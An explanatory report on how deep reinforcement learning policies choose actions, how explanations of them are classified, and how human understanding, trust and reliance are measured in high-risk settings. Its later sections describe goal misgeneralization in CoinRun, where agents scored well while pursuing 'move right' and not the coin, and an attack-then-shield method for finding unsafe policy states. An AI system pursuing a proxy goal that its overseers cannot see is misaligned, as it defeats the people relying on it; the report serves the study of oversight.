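# Human understanding of deep reinforcement learning policies in high-risk use and human-agent cooperation

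## How a deep reinforcement learning policy chooses actions, and why it is hard to read

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network, which is a large mathematical function with adjustable weights, stores what the agent has learned. The best-known early results came from video games. Researchers have since applied the technique to robots, automated vehicles and medical treatment, where a person may have to decide whether to accept what the agent does. This report covers policies that control machines or recommend treatments, and leaves out chatbots, which developers also train with reinforcement learning.

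### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks one of the available actions. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent's control, then moves to a new state and returns a single number, the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It either specifies one action or assigns a probability to each. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of the states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to the next. It assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

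The agent's task is to collect a high return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. If γ (gamma, the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1, the return from step t is

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives in three steps is worth 7.29 now. The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

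A hypothetical hospital robot carrying medicines between wards meets a person in a corridor. It can keep its current speed (Q = 6.0), slow down (Q = 7.2) or detour through another corridor (Q = 7.0). A greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest Q-value, slows the robot down.

One common way to arrive at such numbers is Q-learning. The agent starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after every step:

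$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here s is the state the agent was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward it received and s′ is the state it ended up in. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value the agent currently gives to any action a′ in s′. So r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a second estimate of the same return, which uses slightly more information because it replaces part of the guess with a real reward. The term in brackets is the gap between the two estimates, and the learning rate α (alpha) sets how much of that gap the agent closes.

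Suppose the robot's current Q-value estimate for slowing down is 7.0. It slows, receives a reward of −0.2 for the lost time, and reaches a state whose best action has a Q-value of 8.0. With γ = 0.95, this experience gives a value of −0.2 + 0.95 × 8.0 = 7.4. With α = 0.5, the estimate moves halfway from 7.0 to 7.4, becoming 7.2. During training the robot also sometimes takes a random action, because otherwise it would never test whether actions with low estimates are actually good.

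### From a table to a neural network

The simplest form of Q-learning keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) calls this "totally impractical" for video games, because nothing learned about one state carries over to another. The agent in that paper received four small greyscale screen images at a time, which together contain more than 28,000 pixel values, and a player hardly ever sees exactly the same four images twice.

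A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes images as input and outputs a Q-value for each possible action. Training adjusts the network's weights so that its output for the action taken moves towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the same target used for the table. The program trains on past steps that it draws at random from a memory. With one design and one set of training settings for seven Atari games, the network beat all earlier methods on six and a human expert on three.

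*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced a version of the actor-critic method in which one output (the actor) gives a probability for each action and another (the critic) estimates the return the agent can expect from the current state. Training makes an action more probable when it turns out better than the critic estimated, and less probable when it turns out worse. The two outputs share all of the network except its last layer. The method also handles continuous actions, such as how hard to drive a motor. Someone trying to read the policy gets less information, though, because a robot of this kind in the corridor would give three probabilities and one estimate of return for the whole situation, with no separate estimates for continuing, slowing or detouring.

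### What the three numbers leave unexplained

The Q-values in the corridor determine which action the robot takes, but a reader can learn little else from them. Most of the 7.2 for slowing down probably has nothing to do with slowing down. Huber (2024) points out in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the outputs of such a network mix the value of being in the state with the value of the particular action. The network predicts that the robot will deliver its medicines whichever action it takes, so all three Q-values include the expected reward for delivery. Only the differences between the Q-values affect the choice, and slowing down scores 0.2 higher than the detour and 1.2 higher than continuing.

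Even the gaps between Q-values are hard to interpret. A Q-value is neither a probability nor a measure of confidence, so a nurse who sees 7.2 against 7.0 can't conclude that the choice was nearly a toss-up. Depending on the scale of the rewards, the difference of 0.2 could represent a second of lost time or a small change in the chance of hitting someone. The nurse also can't tell from the Q-values what triggered the slowing. It may have been the person, a trolley behind the person, or a reflection on a wet floor.

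The forecast also holds only if the robot keeps following its own policy. If the nurse stops it by hand two seconds later, the forecast of 7.2 no longer applies.

The value may also be wrong. Mnih and colleagues noted in their Atari work that an agent's current preferences determine what it learns from next. If moving left looks best, for example, most of the training data will come from situations on the left. They trained the agent on a memory of past steps partly to reduce this problem, since doing so spreads training over older behaviour. Still, a robot that began taking detours early in training would have few experiences of slowing down near people. Its value of 7.2 would then be based on little evidence, but would look the same as a 7.2 based on thousands of encounters.

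Inspecting the network does not by itself explain how the policy chooses actions. Networks that work on images typically have millions of interconnected weights, according to Huber, and they contain no explicit rule such as "slow down for people".

### Three differences from explaining a classifier

Much of the research on explaining neural networks began with classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, such as X-rays into healthy and diseased. Some of those methods also work for agents. But unlike a classifier, an agent makes decisions that affect later ones, and it learns from training data that don't contain the right answers.

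**Actions form a sequence.** Huber gives the example of a warehouse robot driving through empty space. An observer who sees only that moment cannot understand the action, because the reason for it is an empty shelf the robot has not yet reached. The hospital robot may likewise slow down partly because it has to turn left in ten metres. Each action also changes the states that follow, so an accurate account of one moment can still miss the plan. To follow the plan, a person has to look at many moments, and a detailed explanation of each soon becomes too much to take in.

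**Rewards arrive late.** A classifier in training gets immediate feedback on each answer, but Mnih and colleagues observed that in a game, the reward for an action may come thousands of steps later. In the form of Q-learning above, a reward directly changes only the Q-value of the action just before it, and affects the values of earlier actions slowly, through later updates. If the hospital robot's designers rewarded it only on delivery, it would receive no reward for anything that happened in the corridor. All three Q-values would be discounted forecasts of a reward some minutes away, so saying that the robot slowed down "because of the reward" would be true but useless as an explanation.

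**The reward gives the goal only indirectly.** The agent learns from numerical rewards, not from examples of the right action, and works out a strategy that makes those rewards large. Even the best strategy for those rewards may not be the one people had in mind. Huber gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess purely by playing against itself. It adopted strategies that had been rare among human players, and some entered human play only after people had studied its games at length.

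The reward used in training may differ from the one an onlooker would assume. For their Atari agent, Mnih and colleagues counted every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1, which made it easier to train one design on several games. They acknowledged that the agent then could not tell large rewards from small ones. A spectator who interpreted its play by the points on the screen would assume the wrong goal. Similarly, a passer-by in the hospital could easily mistake the robot's slowing for courtesy when its designers had only penalized collisions.

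### Local and global, post hoc and intrinsic

Huber opens his dissertation with a drive in his father's new car, which read traffic signs and adjusted its speed to them. At one point it slowed down far more than seemed necessary. The two of them spent the rest of the journey trying to work out whether the car had misread a sign, the cruise control was faulty, or they had missed a sign that the car had read correctly, and whether it would happen again.

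Those two questions call for different explanations. A local explanation covers one decision in one situation, such as why the car braked at a particular moment. A global explanation covers how the policy behaves across situations, including whether and where it tends to brake like that. Neither can replace the other, because explaining why the car braked once doesn't explain why it brakes the next time, and an overview of its habits may not give the reason for any particular decision.

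Researchers also classify explanations by their source. People can read an intrinsic explanation directly from a policy or value function designed to be readable, such as a small decision tree, which reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. A separate method produces a post hoc explanation for a trained policy that was not designed to be readable. *TREX* (2026), a paper on agents that pursue several objectives at once, still sorts the field by these two distinctions. A single agent can call for both intrinsic and post hoc explanations, since designers sometimes make only part of it readable.

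Post hoc explanations may not be true of the policy they describe. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the policy computes or does, and an explanation can match what the policy does without matching what it computes. For example, a small decision tree might pick the same action as the hospital robot's network in 97 of 100 encounters, but base its choice on how far away the person is, while the network responds to the person's shadow. The two would then choose different actions if someone turned off the lights.

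Some explanations are not firmly tied to the policy. For example, researchers have trained programs to explain an agent's actions in words by imitating explanations that people gave for such actions. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that the results may be plausible without being valid, and may raise people's trust without justification. Fidelity alone is not enough either, because an explanation that matches the network perfectly does not help a nurse who cannot understand it.

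### What researchers explain, and how

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, is the most extensive recent survey of the field. It covers more than 250 papers, and its selection ends in 2024. Saulières sorts methods by what they explain and how they explain it. A method may explain the whole policy, a particular sequence of steps, or a single action, and some works fall into more than one category.

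| What the method explains | Works | How, with the number of works |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | 176 | A readable policy, either learned as such or trained to imitate an opaque one (88); a readable description of the task (49); a policy summary, made up for instance of selected clips (29); visual analysis tools (10) |
| A sequence of steps | 13 | Comparison with a sequence in which the agent acts differently (6); the moments that mattered most (4); a readable description of the task (3) |
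| A single action | 90 | The parts of the state that mattered (54); the outcomes the agent expects (31); a few works combine both |

A "readable description of the task" puts the states, actions, rewards or transitions in terms that people use. The hospital robot's state, for example, would be "person, three metres ahead, approaching" instead of several thousand pixels.

Researchers do not agree on how to divide the field. Milani and colleagues also use three groups, but theirs are the features behind an action, the influence of training and of the task, and long-term behaviour. The two schemes classify decision trees differently. Milani and colleagues place them with the features behind single actions, because a tree shows which features led to each choice. Saulières counts them as explanations of the policy, because their main product is a readable version of the whole policy, from which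 the reason for any one action follows. Both descriptions of a tree are correct, so counts like those in the table depend a good deal on how methods are classified.

The same goes for the most striking figure, the only 13 works on sequences. Acting in sequence most plainly separates an agent from a classifier, yet researchers seem to explain it least. Saulières suspects that this comes from the habits of classifier research, which explains either a single decision or the whole model. This is plausible, but the gap is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. Thirteen of the policy summaries also consist of sequences, but Saulières files them under "policy" because they are meant to convey the agent's general behaviour. Few methods take one particular run, such as the robot's trip from the pharmacy to the ward, and explain why it went as it did.

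## What it means to understand a policy and to rely on it appropriately

Every method in Saulières's survey aims to help somebody understand a policy, but asking people whether they understand it is a poor way to find out if the method worked. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, cite a psychological study in which people consistently overrated their understanding of everyday objects, compared with how well they could explain those objects in a diagram.

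Speith and colleagues propose defining understanding by what a person can do, and they group the relevant abilities into six kinds: recognizing, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. Researchers can test these abilities, and different people need different ones. For example, if a program ranks job applicants, a rejected applicant needs to know the reason for one result, the hiring manager needs to know how the program generally uses information about applicants, and a developer needs to know how the code does this.

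Four abilities matter most for someone who works next to the hospital robot or must accept or refuse a policy's treatment advice. The most basic is predicting the next action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested this by having participants predict an agent's choice at each decision point of a game. A person should also be able to name the agent's priorities, such as whether avoiding people matters more than arriving on time. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) asked participants which of two sources of reward an agent preferred.

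Foreseeing failure requires more understanding. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a study of a related skill, in which 70 people looked for the cause of a failure that had already happened. To foresee the next failure, a person has to recognize the same cause in a new situation, as Huber and his father tried to do for the rest of their drive. Finally, a person should be able to say what would have changed the agent's choice, for example that the robot would have kept its speed if the nurse had stood two metres further away.

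Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. A nurse who has watched the robot for a month may correctly predict that it slows down near people, and so do well on the prediction test, without knowing that the network responds to their shadows.

### Mental models, simulatability and situation awareness

A mental model is a person's picture of an agent's goals, the information it uses, what it can do and what it will do next. People form one automatically when they watch an agent, and it may be wrong. Huber gives the example of an observer who thinks that an agent playing the video game Pacman looks at the area in front of it and heads for the ordinary pills. Such agents typically use information from beyond that area, and depending on the reward, they may have a different goal. The observer will still predict many moves correctly, because an agent with a different goal often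 passes over pills on its way.

Simulatability means that a person can work through the policy by hand and arrive at its output. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy et al., 2022) gives the decision tree as the typical case. Suppose the hospital robot's whole policy were a tree with two questions: is anyone within four metres, and if so, is the other corridor free? Anyone could answer the questions and read off "detour". Nobody can do this with a deep Q-network that takes in 28,000 pixel values, although a person may have a good mental model of how such a network behaves. Conversely, a person can apply the tree correctly without knowing what its designers rewarded or where the robot will be fifty steps later.

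Situation awareness comes from research on how people work with complex equipment. Mica Endsley's 1995 definition, quoted by Speith and colleagues, has three levels: perceiving the things around you, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. Paleja and colleagues applied these levels to an artificial teammate in Minecraft and wrote questions for each. The perception questions covered what the person and the agent were currently doing, and the comprehension questions covered what the agent could do and which features it took into account. For projection, people had to predict the agent's next action, say what it would do if the inputs were different, and identify the inputs that would lead to an action they wanted.

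In the corridor, a nurse perceives that the robot is slowing, comprehends that it is slowing because of her and not the trolley behind her, and projects that it will stop if she keeps walking. Her mental model of the robot helps her comprehend and project, and it lasts from one day to the next, but she has to keep updating her situation awareness. If she is reading a chart as the robot comes round the corner, she has no situation awareness, even if she knows the robot well.

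### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

The standard account of trust in machines long predates deep reinforcement learning. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour that trust can lead to. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a nurse believes that a robot stops for people, feels at ease with it, intends to cross in front of it, and then crosses.

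Trust does not always determine reliance. Lee and See mention operators who trust automation and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that people can rely on an adviser they don't trust. A customer may distrust the bank's adviser and still conclude that the advice is the best option available. A customer who generally trusts the adviser may also turn down a particular suggestion.

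Lee and See's examples of inappropriate reliance involve conventional automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. The older literature calls the first error misuse and the second disuse.

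Avoiding both requires trust that matches what the system can do, which Lee and See call calibration. They add two finer requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If one robot handles 99% of encounters safely and another 80%, and the nurse trusts them almost equally, her trust has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions. For example, she might trust the robot in corridors but not at lift doors.

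*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI advice and notes that people may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. Questionnaires about trust therefore can't replace observing behaviour.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

People over-rely on an agent when they follow it where it is wrong, and under-rely on it when they depart from it where it is right. Suppose two doctors receive the same 100 recommendations from a treatment policy, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad. Dr Adams accepts all of them. Dr Baker accepts 72 of the good ones and rejects 15 of the bad ones.

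| | Adams | Baker |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 80 | 72 |
| Good advice rejected (under-reliance) | 0 | 8 |
| Bad advice accepted (over-reliance) | 20 | 5 |
| Bad advice rejected | 0 | 15 |
| Appropriate responses | 80 | 87 |

Baker comes out ahead by seven, but her patients don't necessarily do better. She had to choose a treatment herself in the 23 cases where she rejected the advice, and she beats Adams only if she got at least nine of those right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives a starker example. Two people sort images with a program that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let them see at once when it is right. Both rely on it equally well, following it exactly when it is right, but they end up at 82% and 55% accuracy because one is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%.

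The table also counts every mistake the same. If the advice were "brake now", accepting a bad recommendation would lose a few seconds, while rejecting a good one could kill someone. With these numbers, Adams does better than Baker if a wrongful rejection is more than 15/8 times as harmful as a wrongful acceptance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that researchers should measure errors by the harm they cause.

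The least obvious problem is that much of Baker's "reliance" may be coincidence. Schemmer and colleagues ask people to decide first, then show them the advice, then let them revise. They leave out the cases where the advice merely confirms the first decision, since nobody can tell from those whether the person relied on anything. Two fractions remain, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) writes out as formulas. In words:

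- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person stood firm.

Suppose Baker would have chosen 60 of the 80 good treatments without advice. In the other 20 cases, good advice could correct her, and she took it in 12 (60%). Suppose also that 4 of the 20 bad recommendations matched a mistake she had already made. In the other 16 cases she had been right, and she kept her choice in 15 (94%). In the first table, she appeared better at accepting good advice (90%) than at rejecting bad advice (75%). On this measure she is better at rejecting bad advice, so a hospital that wanted to help her would need to focus on helping her accept good advice.

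Two papers can both report "appropriate reliance" but mean different things by it, because researchers measure it in different ways. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the simple count, ten used the measure of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a third approach, based on whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

Guo and colleagues separate how often a person follows the AI's advice from how well the person chooses when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the share of initial disagreements in which the person ends up following the AI. Baker initially disagreed with the policy 36 times and ended up following it 13 times, a level of 36%. If she could tell good advice from bad perfectly, she would have followed it 20 times. But a colleague who followed it in 20 of the 36 cases at random would also have the right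 level, and would follow about nine bad recommendations. Telling Baker to trust the policy more could well make her decisions worse.

### How far advice moves a decision

A dose is not a yes-or-no decision, so experiments with doses often measure how far the advice moved the person. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, use a formula from earlier work by Ilan Yaniv:

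$$\text{advice weight} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

A doctor plans to give 100 millilitres of fluid an hour. The policy recommends 300, and she settles on 150. The advice weight is (150 − 100) / (300 − 100) = 50 / 200 = 0.25, so she moved a quarter of the way towards the recommendation. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

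Whether moving a quarter of the way was appropriate depends on what the patient needed, which the formula doesn't include. If 100 was right and 300 was dangerous, she should not have moved, and 0.25 is over-reliance. If the patient needed 300, the same 0.25 is under-reliance. If the patient needed 150, she got it right. The number also doesn't reflect the size of the change. Going from 100 to 101 after advice of 104 gives 0.25 too, though hardly anyone would care about that difference. And if half of a group ignores the advice and half adopts it, the mean is 0.5 even though no one compromised.

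In a study by Festor and colleagues, 38 intensive care doctors treated simulated sepsis patients. The weight they gave to the advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. But when asked whether they would stop a recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out, the doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe ones and 29% of the safe ones. Someone who looked only at the advice weights might have concluded that the doctors couldn't tell the difference.

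### Cases that strain the definitions

Raees and Papangelis say it is not appropriate to accept everything from a system that is nearly always right, because the person is merely complying. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by the person's strategy rather than the outcome. They consider reliance appropriate if the person follows whichever can be expected to do better, their own judgment or the AI. In their example, the person is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, following the AI is sensible, and it would be odd to call it inappropriate on the one occasion when the AI is wrong.

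Schemmer and colleagues' distinction between random and systematic errors resolves much of this disagreement. If the errors have no detectable pattern, the person should follow the better party every time. If they have a pattern, a person can learn it. Fok and Weld give the example of experienced photographers, who learn to override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. So Adams did nothing wrong if the 20 bad recommendations looked just like the good ones, but he was careless if Baker picked out 15 of them from the same information. Either way, his record doesn't show whether he understands the policy, since he would presumably have accepted everything from a worse one too.

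Understanding a policy cannot guide a person's reliance on it if there is no time to act. A driver may realize that the car has mistaken a parked lorry for open road and know exactly what it will do next, but have only half a second to react, or about seven metres at 50 km/h. By the definitions above, the driver understands the policy very well, yet an observer would record that the driver followed it into the lorry. Following a policy reflects a person's judgement only if the person had a real chance to do otherwise. Explanations can make this problem worse because reading them takes attention. Paleja and colleagues found that expert players did worse with explanations.

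An explanation may also raise trust in good and bad agents alike. According to Fok and Weld, several experiments found that the mere presence of an explanation makes people trust the AI more, whether or not it is correct. This improves results when the AI is better than the person, so a study that only tests a good AI will report a success. In Lee and See's terms, trust has increased without any gain in resolution. A fairer test makes people choose between agents. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) asked participants which of two Pacman agents they would want to play on their behalf for a given goal, and an explanation that makes both agents look better does not help people make that choice.

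Fok and Weld conclude that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person check the AI's answer. A highlighted path through a maze does this, because the person can trace it to the exit. But if the AI claims that one of three exits is the nearest, they expect the person would need to see the paths to all three. A policy's recommendation is usually a comparative claim of this kind, that one action is better than the others. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes Fok and Weld's general rule, arguing that being able to check the answer is equivalent to usefulness only where the explanation directly reveals the truth, and that explanations can also help through their correlations with the AI's predictions and the features of the case. It agrees, though, that experiments have found little evidence that explanations improve decisions or reliance.

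Adapted advice fits these definitions of appropriate reliance worst. The doctor who chose a dose of 150 neither accepted the policy's 300 nor kept to her own 100. Schemmer and colleagues exclude final answers that match neither the advice nor the first decision, and Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker has to pick one of the two. Yet if the right dose was 160, her compromise was off by 10, her own plan by 60 and the policy's recommendation by 140. Lee and See had already warned that reliance is often a matter of degree. A policy adds a further difficulty, because its next recommendation depends on the patient's state after an hour on 150. Judging whether she adapted the advice well therefore requires looking at the whole course of treatment.

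## The argument that people must understand a policy before high-risk use

If a policy plays Pacman badly, someone restarts the game. The demand that people understand a policy comes up where its mistakes can injure someone and a person has the job of preventing them. Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, put it in terms of the people in charge, who "must discern whether an agent is behaving correctly, or is malfunctioning". Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

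1. A policy can score well on average and still fail in ways that don't show up in the score.
2. A person has the authority to approve the policy, override it or stop it.
3. That authority is only useful if the person can tell when the policy is going wrong.
4. Explanations can give the person that ability.

The argument doesn't prove that people *must* understand the policy, because its last premise is only that explanations can help. If something else prevented more accidents, a hospital could reasonably spend its money on that instead. Several objections below rely on this gap.

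### An agent that scored well with the wrong goal

The best-documented case for the first premise comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies, saws and lava to reach a coin. A program generates new levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing a route. The agent gets a reward only for reaching the coin.

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined a network that had trained on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps and failed only about one level in 200. It was an actor-critic network, so it estimated its expected return, which in CoinRun is roughly the chance of reaching the coin. Hilton and colleagues sorted the activity in one of the network's middle layers into a small number of patterns, some of which responded to coins and others to saws or enemies. They then calculated how much each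 pattern affected the estimated return and coloured the screen to show which objects raised it and which lowered it.

The display explained several failures. In one, an enemy passed in front of a saw while the agent was in mid-air, and the agent drifted towards the hidden saw because the network has no memory. The display also showed harmless mistakes, such as a single step in which the estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

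To check their interpretation, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights to blind the agent to saws. Failures caused by saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while other failures hardly changed. But when they made the saws invisible and left the network unedited, saws caused failures in 32.20% of levels. The network evidently had other ways of detecting saws, which the display did not show.

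Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, where the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level, and then moved the coin. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had learned to go right, which in training had always earned the same reward as going to the coin. Anyone who had read only the account above would have wrongly concluded that the agent recognized coins and was trying to reach them.

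The same researchers tested the network that Hilton and colleagues had published, and it also ignored the coin. They used a slightly different version of the game from the one it had trained on, so the moved coin may not be the only reason. Still, the fault came with the standard game. Nobody had planted it, and a careful inspection of the network had not revealed it.

Langosco and colleagues also examined their network's estimates of return across 950 images and found that the estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, while a visible coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall passable, the estimate was highest just in front of the wall, yet the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The network's estimates and its actions reflected two different wrong goals, being at the wall and moving right. Someone who used the estimated return to explain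 the agent's actions would have given the wrong reason for them.

### How far the CoinRun result goes

An agent that always runs right sometimes hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent, and suggests that the small difference may exist only because the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. A tester who saw only the 59% figure would probably have concluded that the agent was mediocre at collecting coins, when it was very good at a different task.

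Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to tell the two apart. They say that a policy has generalized to the wrong goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and, on average over its runs there,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

Here τ (tau) is the path the agent took. The left side is the probability of that path for an agent that pursues some goal, averaged over many possible goals. The right side is its probability for a policy that pursues no particular goal, averaged over many such policies. In a small grid world, the calculated probability of goal-directed behaviour was 0.9999 for an agent that headed for the place where the goal used to be, and 0.0674 for an agent that had memorized a route and got lost. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments, so in practice people have to judge whether behaviour is goal-directed by watching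 the agent.

The fault is fairly easy to fix once someone knows about it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the fault. A replication in a separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varied the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level, and the agent then found coins anywhere.

These results come from a video game, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they are. Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions, neither of which is unusual. The training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and something must coincide with the reward in training but stop coinciding with it later. Suppose the hospital robot from earlier always found a nurse waiting at the ward desk during training. It might learn to drive to the desk and not to the nurse, and its delivery record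 would be excellent until the ward rearranged its furniture and the nurse was no longer at the desk. Checking the reward wouldn't help, because the designers would have rewarded exactly what they wanted.

### Testing and formal verification

The obvious objection is that a test revealed the CoinRun agent's flaw after an explanation had failed to. Moving a coin also takes much less work than analysing a network. A hospital could likewise test its robot in thousands of simulated wards, with the desks, lights and staff rearranged, without analysing the robot's network.

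Testing does better in this case. The usual reply is that tests cover only the variations somebody thought of, and that explanations can suggest which ones to try. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin because they already suspected that the agent might confuse it with the end of the level. That suspicion required some understanding, but mostly of the training levels, and they could have formed it without inspecting the network. Their later inspection of the network was more useful because it showed that the agent's estimate of return was wrong in a different way from its actions.

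The policies that most need checking may also be the hardest to explain. Hilton and colleagues trained networks on different numbers of levels and had two researchers rate how many of the patterns inside them they could interpret. With 100 training levels, the agents completed 62–64% of new levels, and the raters could interpret about 20% of the patterns on average. With 100,000 levels, the figures were about 99% and 84%. The raters could partly guess which network they were looking at. Hilton and colleagues also call their general hypothesis, that varied training makes networks interpretable, "highly unproven". If it holds, a policy with narrow experience is more likely to fail in a new situation and harder to explain.

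Formal verification goes further than testing by proving mathematically that a policy has some property for every input in a defined set. If the robot's sensors report distances, engineers might prove that it never keeps its speed when an obstacle is less than a metre away, which no number of test runs could establish.

It is hard to state what to prove. If the input comes from a camera, the engineers would need to define the set of all images that contain a person, which nobody knows how to do. A proof also covers only the property someone chose. Even with a proof that it never jumps into lava, the CoinRun agent would still have run past the coin. Verification is therefore a good answer to the first premise for hazards that people can specify in terms of the inputs, but it does little to establish what the agent is pursuing.

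### Overseers who are too slow or too deferential

The second premise can hold formally but fail in practice. The driver described earlier had the authority to brake, but half a second was too little time to use it. Other overseers have time but don't use it because they are used to the machine being right, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects on these grounds to laws that rely on a human overseer. It favours Ben Green's proposal for institutional oversight, which would require an organization to justify and evaluate its use of an AI system and get democratic approval for it.

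People don't always defer. In the study by Festor and colleagues, intensive care doctors said they would stop most of the unsafe recommendations. People can also use their authority long before an emergency, by deciding whether to buy the robot, which corridors it may use, and whether to withdraw it after a near miss. These decisions can take longer than half a second, but they call for global explanations, since a manager who is choosing corridors needs to know how the robot usually behaves. Green's proposal therefore moves the need for understanding to a committee rather than removing it.

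When there is only half a second to intervene, a safety shield can block an unsafe action. The shield is a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and substitutes a safer one if the action would break a rule. It is fast, and it checks just as reliably after a long run without errors. If the hospital robot were about to keep its speed with someone a metre in front of it, the shield would make it brake.

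Shields and explanations can work together, as the method of Shefin and colleagues shows. They train two additional Q-functions for a finished policy. One estimates the future reward from the task, and the other estimates the future cost of safety violations:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,t'-t}\, c(s_{t'},a_{t'})\Big]$$

The term c is the cost of breaking a safety rule at a given step. Their program then draws a graph in which nodes are groups of similar situations and arrows are actions, with both estimates attached. Developers look for situations where the policy chooses an action whose risk exceeds a threshold, and attack the agent there. In one experiment, this cut the agent's safety by about 72% at an attack rate of 50%. Shefin and colleagues then patched the policy with a shield and a separate safe policy, without retraining it, and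 its safety improved significantly.

In this case the explanation helped developers find weaknesses before use, which is different from helping a nurse in a corridor. The risk estimates were also off by up to about a third. A shield has the same limitation as a proof, because it blocks only what its designers defined as harm. An agent that avoids everyone but delivers the medicine to an empty desk breaks no safety rule. In medicine, a shield could enforce a maximum dose, but many doses below the maximum harm some patients and not others.

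### Medicine uses treatments it can't explain

Alex John London disputes the third premise in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and lithium steadies the mood of many patients for reasons that are still uncertain. London argues that medicine rightly accepts such treatments if careful studies show that they work. Theories about why a treatment works have often been wrong, so a convincing explanation is weaker evidence than a good trial. He thinks regulators should require proof that an AI system is accurate and reliable for a specific purpose, but should not require that anyone be able to explain it.

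This is a strong argument against requiring doctors to understand a network's inner workings, but a weaker one against requiring them to understand its behaviour. A doctor who couldn't say how aspirin works still knew the usual dose, the common side effects and which patients shouldn't take it, and so could predict what the drug would do and foresee some of its failures. A global explanation of a policy is supposed to provide roughly the same ability, and a good set of trials might provide it just as well.

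A treatment policy also differs from a pill, which is the same in a trial as in later use. The policy's actions vary by patient and by hour, and a trial tests only the actions it chooses for the participants. If the next hospital admits older patients or measures blood pressure differently, the policy may face situations that were rare in the trial. The average trial result would then be a poor guide to how well the policy handles those situations, much as the CoinRun agent's near-perfect record was a poor guide to its performance on levels with a moved coin.

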